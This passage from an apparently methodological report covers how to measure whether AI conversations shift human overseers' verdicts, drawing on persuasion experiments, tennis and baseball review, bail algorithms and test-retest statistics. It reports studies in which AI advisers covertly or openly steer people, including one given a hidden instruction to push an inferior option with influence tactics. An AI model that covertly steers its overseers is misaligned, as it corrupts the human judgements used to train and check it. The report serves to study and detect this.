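Researchers can set a different limit if they suspect a different kind of violation. If the difference in gaps had instead been widening by a steady 2 points a round, they might expect the trend to continue roughly as before. Extending it exactly would reduce the estimate from 8 to 6 points, and allowing the slope to change by up to 1 point would give a range of 5 to 7. If researchers are sure that the manager's instruction could only have raised the estimate, and by no more than 2 points, the range is 6 to 8. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024)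 replaces the fixed limit with a judgement about how likely violations of different sizes are.

A small study that reports only "6 to 10" would make its result look far more certain than it is, because that range leaves out sampling error. With a standard error of 4 points, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 15.8. Widening it by 2 points at each end gives −1.8 to 17.8, which includes zero. Even this interval treats the largest earlier change as known, though noise alone could easily produce a 2-point change. Rambachan and Roth's HonestDiD software accounts for uncertainty in both the estimate and the earlier trends.

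### Trends that are parallel on only one scale

Parallel trends in agreement can hold in percentage points but fail on another scale, or the reverse. A common alternative is log-odds, which is $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a proportion $p$. Suppose the discussed list starts at 50% agreement with the AI's lean and the undiscussed list at 85%. The AI has no effect, but a new manager raises the exposed overseers' agreement with that lean by 0.5 in log-odds on every case. The controls' verdicts don't change.

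| Exposed overseers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed list | 50% | 62.2% | +12.2 points |
| Undiscussed list | 85% | 90.3% | +5.3 points |

The triple difference is 6.9 points, nearly as large as the 8 points in the invented study, even though the manager affected both lists equally on the log-odds scale. The undiscussed list moved less in percentage points because it had less room to rise.

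Switching to log-odds doesn't always help. If the manager had instead raised both lists by 5 points, from 50% to 55% and from 85% to 90%, the triple difference in percentage points would correctly be zero. In log-odds, the lists would have risen by 0.20 and 0.46, and that gap would look as if discussing a case made overseers resist the AI.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, identify the conditions under which the choice of scale does not matter. Trends are parallel under every order-preserving transformation of the outcome only if the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, would have changed equally in both groups without treatment. That happens if treatment is as good as random, if neither group's distribution would have changed, or if the population is a mixture of these two cases. According to the review *What's Trending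 in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), random assignment is the most prominent case in which such conditions may hold, and most difference-in-differences studies probably don't meet them.

This result applies directly to scores. If one group's scores would all have risen from 40 to 44 and another's from 60 to 64, the trends are parallel in points but not in percentage growth. Individual yes-or-no verdicts don't have this problem, because trends that are parallel when the verdicts are coded as 0 and 1 stay parallel with any other two numbers. The log-odds problem arises because the analyst transforms each group's percentage, not the individual verdicts.

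Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test of whether trends can be parallel on every scale. Suppose the share of controls' scores below 20 falls from 10% to 2%, while the exposed overseers' share starts at 5%. An equal fall of 8 percentage points would leave the exposed group at −3%, which is impossible, so trends cannot be parallel on every scale. In Roth and Sant'Anna's example, on American minimum wages, the assumption implied negative numbers of workers at some wages in data from 2007 to 2015, but not to any significant extent in data from 2010 to 2015. As with other pre-tests, passing is weak evidence that the assumption holds.

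The best protection is to start both lists at the same level, as the invented study does by pairing cases with the same first verdict. A shift that is equal for both lists on one scale will then usually be equal on others. The study's concentrated effect is about two thirds of the total effect in both percentage points (8 out of 12) and log-odds (0.33 out of 0.50).

Researchers should match the lists case by case, because lists with the same average agreement can respond differently to the same shift. Average agreement is 50% on a list where overseers split evenly over every case, and also on a list with 5% agreement on half the cases and 95% on the rest. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds raises the average by 12.2 percentage points on the first list but by only about 2.4 on the second. If researchers cannot do this matching, they should choose percentage points or log-odds as the main scale before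 seeing the results, and report the other as well. An effect concentrated in the discussed cases is poor evidence that discussing a case mattered if it disappears on the other scale.

### Hawk-Eye review in tennis

Two studies of professional decision-makers show how researchers defend a comparison they could not randomise. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) examine tennis officials' calls before and after tournaments let players challenge them using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment, but after a challenge the system could publicly overturn the call. Some tournaments were already recording ball positions with Hawk-Eye before they allowed challenges, so officials' mistakes could be measured accurately in both periods.

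The study compares 109 matches without review and 589 with it. Among balls up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often under review. Among balls up to 20 mm inside, they wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid mistaken "out" calls in particular. Such a call stops the rally, and if it is overturned, the umpire has to make another contentious decision about whether to award or replay the point.

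The study had no unexposed officials to serve as controls, so the comparison assumes that nothing else moved close calls toward "in" over the same period. To support this assumption, Almog and colleagues report that the speed and position of the balls were similar in both periods, and that adjusting for speed, score and type of match changed the rise in mistaken "in" calls only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. A leading official also told them that umpires' training and assessment, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had not changed substantially.

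The two kinds of mistake moved in opposite directions, which also helps narrow down the cause. Harder shots or tired officials should increase both, whereas a new readiness to call "in" leads to more out balls called in and fewer in balls called out. But a change in officiating custom could produce the same pattern without Hawk-Eye, and subtracting one kind of mistake from the other would not remove that change's effect.

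A stricter check uses only tournaments that appear in both periods. This reduces the contrast between the two kinds of mistake from 14.5 to 10.2 points and raises the p-value from 0.034 to 0.152. The smaller sample explains some of the lost precision, and the contrast stays between 7.7 and 12.5 points when any one tournament is left out. Even so, the most comparable data are still consistent with no effect.

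The timing of the change also offers some support. The share of very close balls that officials called "in" was falling by 0.62 points a month before review began and rose by 0.61 points a month afterwards. Assuming the earlier trend would have continued therefore makes the estimated effect larger, though seven tournaments give only a rough estimate of a trend.

Almog and colleagues also look within matches, where the officials and the tournament stay the same. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, officials became more likely to call later close balls "in". The increase was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. Almog and colleagues treat this as suggestive because players choose when to challenge, but a slow change in officiating customs would not easily explain it.

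### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants whom an algorithm rated as low or moderate risk. Judges could already see the ratings, and high-risk cases received no such recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares how decisions changed in low- and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases. Albright found no sign of different trends before the policy, and adding controls barely changed the result.

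The comparison cases are high-risk cases before judges who were also receiving recommendations, so they resemble undiscussed cases rather than the cases of control overseers. If the policy also made judges more lenient toward high-risk defendants, subtracting that change would hide part of its effect. The estimate is closest to a concentrated effect, but the two kinds of case differ by design, unlike the discussed and undiscussed lists in a randomised study. Judges presumably released fewer high-risk defendants without money bail to begin with, so a general move toward leniency might not have changed both groups' release rates by the same number of percentage points.

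Albright partly addresses this by looking only at cases near the cut-off. Scores of 6 to 13 counted as moderate risk and scores of 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A defendant just below the cut-off is much like one just above it, apart from the risk label and, after June 2011, the recommendation. Comparing the jump in decisions at the cut-off before and after the policy removes the effect of the label, if that effect stayed the same. This comparison gave an increase of around 40%.

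But the label's effect may have changed, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had previously ignored. Checking for parallel trends before June 2011 could not detect this change, since the requirement and the recommendations arrived together. Albright therefore treats the original estimates as upper bounds. Albright estimated how often judges had ignored the ratings by using the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduced the estimate to between 30% and 40% for cases near the high-risk cut-off.

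Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Telling a judge that such a person is low risk adds almost no information, yet the share of decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. This makes it much harder to attribute the whole effect to judges paying new attention to the ratings.

The response to the Kentucky policy may not have lasted. The Intercept (2020) reported that an earlier study found the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, but the effect soon wore off as judges returned to their old habits. A study that stopped after a few months would have missed the decline. Following overseers for longer would show whether the AI's influence also fades, but the bounds on the estimate would widen with every round.

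## How large and how widely spread AI effects have been in studies

A company running the invented study for real would not know beforehand that the total effect is 12 points, or that a third of it spreads to undiscussed cases. It would have to guess these figures when choosing a sample size, because a study large enough to detect a 12-point effect may be much too small to detect a 3-point one. Experiments on AI influence can help it guess, but they measured influence in different ways and at different moments, and almost none tested people who judge AI outputs for a living.

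### Decisions made with the AI at hand

The largest effects come from people who decide while they are working with the AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. The participants had to estimate how well an advisory programme had worked for the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible answers. One of them, described by Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants did not know that anyone had assigned it a side.

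Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. They report this as an effect of 72 percentage points, the gap between the average share of people who chose an option when their agent favoured it (about 86%) and when their agent favoured the alternative (about 14%).

The invented study instead measures how far the AI raises agreement with its lean. Since a coin picked the lean, people who ignored the agent completely would still have matched it half the time. The comparable figure is therefore

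$$86 - 50 = 36 \text{ points,}$$

or half the reported effect. A planner who copied the 72 points would be assuming an effect twice as large as the one these analysts showed.

Even 36 points is probably too high for overseers who record a verdict before they encounter the AI, because most of the analysts had not committed to a position first. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

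People who had already taken a side still switched often. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% changed to its option. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the agent's effect on switching at 53 points, which suggests that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. If half of a group starts on the agent's side and half starts against it, agreement ends at

$$0.5 \times 93 + 0.5 \times 60 = 76.5\%,$$

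a rise of 26.5 points. This estimate is rough, because few participants spoke before the agent did, and those who did may have held unusually firm views.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean moved the choice between expanding and ending the programme by 17 points (8.5 on the invented study's scale), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its leans on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis deserves less weight than the 86%, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the decisions that lead to it.

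An AI could similarly steer an overseer's verdicts by changing a general standard, as in the earlier ibuprofen example, but the trial could not have detected this kind of spread by measuring agreement with the agent's lean. Each decision had its own coin flip, so a change in an analyst's general outlook would have favoured the lean on some decisions and opposed it on others. The 36 points are therefore a concentrated effect. Ordinary agents are more consistent. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An AI like that would push every overseer in the same direction, which leaves more room for a generalized effect than the trial did.

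The trial has some weaknesses. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data, though that seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point gap. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. More importantly for a study of overseers, the trial measured only choices made during the session, so it does not show what the same analysts would have decided a week later without the agent.

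When Herdağdelen and colleagues' participants gave written reasons after the task, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Researchers could ask overseers for a one-line reason with each verdict and compare it with the transcripts. A repeated argument would show that the conversation affected what the overseer wrote, even if the verdict stayed the same. It would not prove persuasion, since Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along.

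Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another trial, in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options in everyday decisions before and after consulting AI. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a friend. One AI adviser was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and one had that instruction plus a set of known influence tactics. The two advisers with the hidden instruction shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. More than three quarters of the people who consulted these two advisers still called them helpful.

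This is closer to the invented study's total effect because it has a first measurement and a comparison group. However, the comparison group also talked with an AI, so the subtraction removes any effect of talking with an AI that doesn't depend on what the AI argues for. "Up to 38" is the largest shift, not the average.

### Overseers who stop saying "I don't know"

An AI can also change whether people give a verdict at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The AI nearly always got these questions wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a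 correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Share of questions participants declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a, no payment for accuracy | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b, no payment for accuracy | 44% | 3% |
| Experiment 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% |
| Experiment 2, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% |
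| Experiment 3, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% |

It made little difference whether participants chose to ask the AI, as in the first four experiments in the table, or saw its advice automatically, as in experiment 4. Without payment for accuracy, people who had the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people who did not. Yet in the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

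Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In experiment 2, paid participants with the AI got 17% of questions right, declined 2% and got about 81% wrong. They lost an average of 6.4 cents a question, while paid participants without the AI lost about 1.3 cents. Either group would have lost nothing by declining every question. Payment did make people ask for the AI's advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Researchers should therefore pay overseers in a study the way the company normally pays them, because an unusual bonus for accuracy could make the AI look less influential than it is in ordinary work.

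These results concern the total effect, since they compare people who had the AI with people who did not. Marcoccia and colleagues gave the group with the AI access to it on every question, so they could not separate the concentrated effect from the generalized one. Their questions also had correct answers, and the AI was almost always wrong. People may behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

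Many overseers have an equivalent of "I don't know", such as marking a case as unsure or passing it to a senior colleague. If the AI makes them do this less often, the estimate depends heavily on how researchers count those cases. Suppose that 100 discussed cases get these verdicts:

| Verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI's lean | 40 | 55 |
| Disagrees with the AI's lean | 40 | 45 |
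| Unsure | 20 | 0 |

Agreement has risen by 15 points as a share of all cases, but only from 50% to 55% if researchers drop the unsure verdicts. If the 20 unsure cases had split evenly between the other two rows, dropping unsure verdicts would show no change in agreement, even though the overseers had begun giving firm verdicts on cases they had been unsure about.

So overseers need an "unsure" option on both dates, and researchers should analyse its use as a separate outcome, with the same four-way comparison. For the main outcome, it is simplest to decide, before seeing any data, that "unsure" counts as not agreeing with the lean. Forcing overseers to choose would avoid the coding problem but hide one of the largest effects found in experiments on AI advice.

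### After the conversation ends

An overseer may give a verdict that goes into training data days after last talking with the AI. Two early studies found that an AI's bias can keep affecting people's judgements after its help ends. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify images in a made-up medical task with help from an AI that made a systematic error. When the help stopped, people who had received it went on making the same kind of error. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased in their judgements, often without realising how much it had influenced them.

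Both studies are relevant to the generalized effect, because people carried the bias over to judgements they made without an AI answer. But the tasks were simple, and one bias applied to a whole series of similar items. An overseer who moves from a medical answer to a piece of code has much less opportunity to repeat the same mistake. Evidence from experienced professionals over longer periods is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian endoscopy studies showed.

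Opinions can also stay changed for some time, as they did in the moral judgement experiment described earlier. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken participants' views on an issue such as housing or immigration, or talked with them about something non-political. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that conversations could strengthen views.

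If overseers react the same way, almost all of the AI's effect will come from cases where its lean conflicts with the first verdict. Half of the first verdicts in the invented study already agree with the lean, so a 12-point total effect requires the AI to change about 24% of the other half. The closest figure for the analysts, who still had access to their agent, is 53%.

An overseer may also become less sure of a verdict without changing it. Asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each verdict would detect this, and might give an early sign of which verdicts will change later. It is hard to predict whether AI exposure will raise or lower confidence. Confidence fell when an AI argued against people's political views, but rose steeply when an AI offered answers about films to people who had no answer of their own.

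### Open persuasion and covert persuasion

The way the AI argues appears to matter more than how long people use it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

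Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Both are total effects on the issue the AI argued about, compared with people who used a chatbot that was not set up to change their minds.

The 1-point effect is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never discussed the policy. If only a tenth of them discussed it, the effect on those people could have been 10 points. So the result is good evidence that covert persuasion did little in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that an AI cannot covertly persuade someone who keeps talking about the subject. The 21-point effect may also have shrunk in the following weeks.

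Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong effects in studies have not turned into real-world persuasion. One of those studies found that AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

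That objection applies less to overseers. Voters can close the chat window, but a company can make talking with the AI part of an overseer's job, and the overseer is paid to think about the case. The 21-point effect may therefore be a better guide for cases that an overseer and an AI discuss at length. When overseers use an assistant for other things and it only occasionally touches on the kind of case they judge, the 1-point effect is a better guide.

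Overseers' cases also differ from political issues. Most people have heard arguments about immigration for years, but an overseer may have spent two minutes on a chatbot's answer about antihistamines, and a first verdict formed that quickly is probably easier to change. However, experienced overseers have guidelines to consult, and a clear rule may settle a case whatever the AI argues.

A planner whose overseers record "acceptable" or "unacceptable" cannot simply reuse an effect measured in points on a scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Most of a small average shift may come from people who moved from 30 to 35 or from 80 to 84 and would still give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so the result does not mean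 that 4% of people changed sides.

### How far the influence spreads

In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022), Alexander Coppock and Donald Green used experiments that persuaded people on one political issue to test whether their opinions on related issues also changed. Those opinions mostly changed little or not at all. Similarly, in the moral judgement experiment, ratings moved only on the scenarios that the steering chatbot had discussed. If overseers respond the same way, the generalized effect will be small.

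These findings conflict less with Vicente and Matute's than they seem to. In the medical classification task, each new image called for the same judgement as the last, so a person who had learned a faulty rule applied it again. Political opinions are separate judgements, and someone can come to support a higher minimum wage without reconsidering rent control. Overseers see both kinds of case, which supports the earlier guess that the AI's influence spreads much more to near-duplicates than to distant cases.

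Baseball provides a test of how widely effects spread among professionals who make hundreds of similar judgements. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge that call. A camera system then shows where the ball went and upholds or overturns the call. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges in 2026, a little over four a game, and the system overturned the call in 53.6% of them.

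Lee and colleagues estimated where each edge of the zone lay in practice, meaning the location at which umpires were equally likely to call a ball or a strike. They then asked how that boundary moved during the rest of a game after the system overturned a call. Umpires who had just had a call upheld served as the comparison, and the three edges that the ruling did not concern served as something like undiscussed cases. The calculation is a triple difference:

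$$(\text{overturned} - \text{upheld})_{\text{reviewed edge}} - (\text{overturned} - \text{upheld})_{\text{other edges}}.$$

After a ruling that the umpire's zone was too small, the boundary on the reviewed edge moved outward for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After a ruling that it was too large, the boundary tended to move inward, but not significantly (p = 0.145). No other edge shifted significantly. At the start of the umpire's next game, before any new correction, Lee and colleagues could no longer detect either shift (p = 0.996 and p = 0.670).

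The umpires' response therefore looks concentrated and brief, but the evidence is not strong. Most of the estimates for single edges on the reviewed side also had confidence intervals that included zero, and a significant shift in one place and a non-significant shift in another do not show that the two shifts differ. The intervals for the next game were wide enough to include a small lasting effect. Players also chose which calls to challenge, so overturned and upheld calls may have differed in other ways.

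Over the whole 2026 season, however, umpires' boundaries moved inward by more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted. Umpires wrongly called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs that passed just outside the edge of the zone, compared with an average of 41.9% in the earlier seasons. The opposite mistake, calling a strike a ball, stayed at about 15% for four-seam fastballs but rose from 13.3% to 18.1% for changeups, which are slower.

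This is a large change in calls that mostly went unchallenged, similar to the tennis officials' shift after Hawk-Eye review began. Working under automated review could have changed the umpires' calls in general, but the league also adopted a new definition of the strike zone in 2026. It introduced challenges for every umpire at the same time, so Lee and colleagues had no unexposed umpires whose change they could subtract. They describe the shift as a departure from the earlier trend, not as an effect of the challenge system.

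A researcher who looked only at what umpires did after single corrections could wrongly conclude that the system had hardly changed them. Researchers studying overseers could make the same mistake if they compared only discussed and undiscussed cases, without controls.

The camera system also gave umpires rulings without any reasons that would apply elsewhere. An AI that explains why a missing drug warning is harmless supplies a general principle, so its influence could spread further. The baseball result is therefore a better guide to software that reverses overseers' verdicts than to software that discusses them.

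### What a planner can assume

None of these studies gives the total effect of an AI conversation on an overseer's verdicts a week or two later, so any planning figure is partly a judgement. For cases that overseers discuss with the AI at some length, a total effect of 5 to 20 percentage points seems reasonable. The top of that range is close to the effect of one open political conversation, and the bottom allows for overseers who hold firmer views or return to their first verdict after the conversation. If the AI mentions the cases only in passing, 1 or 2 points is a safer assumption.

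The share of the effect that spreads is even less certain. A planner might assume that between none and a third of the total effect carries over to undiscussed cases on the same topic, and more to near-duplicates. In the invented study, 4 of the 12 points carried over, which is at the upper end of that range. If the total effect were 5 points and a third carried over, the generalized effect would be 1.7 points and the concentrated effect 3.3, both very hard to measure. The generalized effect could also be negative, as the data from the Dane County courtroom weakly suggested.

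Effects from a live session need a large discount before they can serve as estimates of lasting change. Some people go along with an AI because disagreeing takes effort, particularly if it has already written code that depends on its preferred option. They may return to their own opinion as soon as they work alone. Others accept an argument but forget it within a few days. If half of the analysts' 36 points came from going along, and half of the rest faded before a second verdict two weeks later, 9 points would remain:

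$$36 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 9.$$

Nobody has measured either of those halves, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly a large effect can shrink. For the invented study to find its 12 points, a third of the 36 would have to remain.

Repeated contact could work in the other direction, because an overseer who talks with the same AI every day for a year may hear the same general argument about dozens of cases and come to trust it more. The analysts had only one session. The eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, but that chatbot tried to persuade people only when its topic came up. Very little evidence exists yet on overseers who discuss similar cases with an AI every week, the situation that matters most to companies using AI to help with oversight.

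A company should not apply the discount if its overseers always have the AI open when they record verdicts for training, because the effect during the session then reaches the model, even if it would disappear by the next morning. If overseers record verdicts without the AI, the later effect matters. A study can cover both situations by collecting one set of verdicts straight after the conversations and another two weeks later without the AI, with control overseers judging the same cases on both dates.

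## Test-retest noise, sample sizes and statistical inference

An overseer who judges the same case twice may give two different verdicts, even without talking to anyone in between. In studies of repeated judgments, people change between 10% and 30% of their answers this way, which is as large as most AI effects a study planner might assume. These chance changes go in both directions, so they largely cancel out over enough people and cases. The number of people and cases a study needs depends mainly on how often verdicts change by chance and how much overseers differ in their response to the AI.

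### How often people change their own verdicts

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, then judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with rates for individual dilemmas between 8% and 20%. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The flip rate is therefore 14% if only reversals count, but 25% if the midpoint counts as a separate verdict, as "unsure" would for overseers.

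Few of these reversals look like considered changes of mind. Most participants returned for a third round, and those who had crossed the midpoint once were more likely to cross it again, whereas people with new reasons would probably have kept their new answer. Only about 19% of the first round of reversals came from people who said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind.

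In an earlier study of the same kind of dilemma, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues concluded that moral judgment is strongly consistent. Participants answered yes or no to five dilemmas in two sessions, and their average answers correlated at 0.66 between sessions. But someone who says yes to the first dilemma and no to the second, then swaps the two answers a week later, has the same average both times, so the correlation doesn't show how often single verdicts flip. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same correlation in ratings that crossed the midpoint 14% of the time.

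People change their answers mostly on contested cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on choices where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on three choices that divided them.

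The rate of those departures understates the flip rate. Someone who picks the same patient 80% of the time departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two independent answers from that person differ $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time. After allowing for variation among participants, the kidney figures imply a flip rate of roughly 17% to 20% on the divisive choices.

Experts are more consistent overall but show the same pattern. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners pairs of fingerprints that they had compared about seven months before, without telling them. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90% of their decisions that they did not. For comparisons they had rated as difficult, these figures were only 69% and 70%.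 They also decided whether each crime-scene print was good enough to identify someone. On prints that had split the examiners the first time, individual examiners reversed that decision 17% of the time. A case bank that keeps only the cases on which a pilot group disagrees will consist largely of cases like those prints.

There is less evidence about people who judge AI outputs. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers in the field rarely report this figure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM, a public set of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points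 apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 20% figure is not quite a flip rate, because a 15-point change may not move a score across a pass mark.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and returned three days later to compare 75 of the same pairs. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). The other 32% may include moves to "about the same" as well as outright reversals. Participants kept 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. With so few people, the true share of changes could easily be anywhere from a fifth to two fifths.

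A flip rate of 20% is a sensible starting point for contested cases with two possible verdicts, and the calculations below are worth redoing with 10% and 30%. An estimate from a pilot on the company's own cases would be better than any of these figures.

### Remembered verdicts

A retest overstates overseers' consistency when they remember and repeat their first verdicts. To limit this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds, and Boerstler and colleagues swapped the two patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the facts about them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators instead saw some pairs of AI responses again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order.

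In Ulery and colleagues' data, most of the inconsistency seen after seven months had already appeared within days. Examiners who saw the same print again after a median of seven days repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether it was good enough to identify someone, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Memory could explain the difference, but so could real changes in the examiners' standards over those months.

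Planners can overestimate a study's power if they take the flip rate from a retest with a much shorter gap. Suppose overseers in a pilot judge the cases twice in one afternoon and flip 10% of their verdicts, but the real study leaves two weeks between rounds and the flip rate is 20%. If the planner used the pilot's rate and expected an 80% chance of detecting the concentrated effect, the actual chance would be about 63%.

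Once the study is running, the control overseers' flip rate is the right baseline. They judge the same cases on the same dates as the exposed overseers, so their flip rate includes the same noise and memory effects. The exposed overseers' flip rate on cases they did not discuss with the AI is a poor substitute, because the AI's influence may have carried over to some of those verdicts.

Controls also show how much a single overseer's verdicts change without AI exposure. At a flip rate of 20%, an unexposed overseer changes 4 verdicts out of 20 on average, and about one in five such overseers changes 6 or more. Six changed verdicts after a conversation with an AI are therefore very weak evidence that the AI influenced the overseer.

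Memory can reduce both the noise and the AI's effect on verdicts. An exposed overseer may find the AI's argument convincing but repeat the old verdict because they remember giving it. Comparison with the control group cannot correct for this, because controls have no new argument to resist. A longer gap between rounds helps, but it also exposes overseers to more news and gives controls more chances to encounter an AI.

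### Deriving the variance

Take one overseer's change on one case, $\Delta Y$, which is 1 for a move towards the AI's lean, $-1$ for a move away from it and 0 for no change. If moves in the two directions are equally common, the average change is zero. Its square is 1 whenever the verdict changes, which happens with probability $f$, the flip rate. So

$$\text{Var}(\Delta Y) = E[\Delta Y^2] - (E[\Delta Y])^2 = f - 0 = f.$$

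Flip rates differ from case to case, but only the average matters for what follows. A small drift also has little effect on the variance. The controls' 2-point rise on the discussed list would lower it only from 0.20 to 0.1996.

If flips on different cases are independent, averaging an overseer's changes over $m$ cases divides the variance by $m$. The triple difference uses the gap between two such averages, one for each list, so flips contribute $2f/m$ to the variance of each overseer's gap.

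Overseers would still differ from one another if each judged so many cases that flips averaged out completely. One person may be easily persuaded and another may ignore the AI, and something in a control's life may happen to bear on one list more than the other. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of these lasting differences in the gap. Each overseer's gap then has variance $2f/m + s^2$. Averaging over $N$ overseers divides this by $N$, and subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles it:

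$$\text{Var}(\text{triple difference}) = \frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{2f}{m} + s^2\right).$$

The total and generalized effects each use only one list, so flips contribute half as much:

$$\text{Var}(\text{one-list estimate}) = \frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{f}{m} + s^2\right).$$

Strictly, $s$ in the second formula is a different quantity, the spread among overseers in their change on one list. It is probably larger, because it includes shifts that affect all of an overseer's verdicts, which subtracting one list from the other would remove. Researchers can limit this spread by choosing a case bank in which the AI leans towards "acceptable" about as often as "unacceptable". An overseer who becomes more lenient will then agree with the AI more on some cases and less on others, and these changes will roughly cancel.

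### How many overseers the study needs

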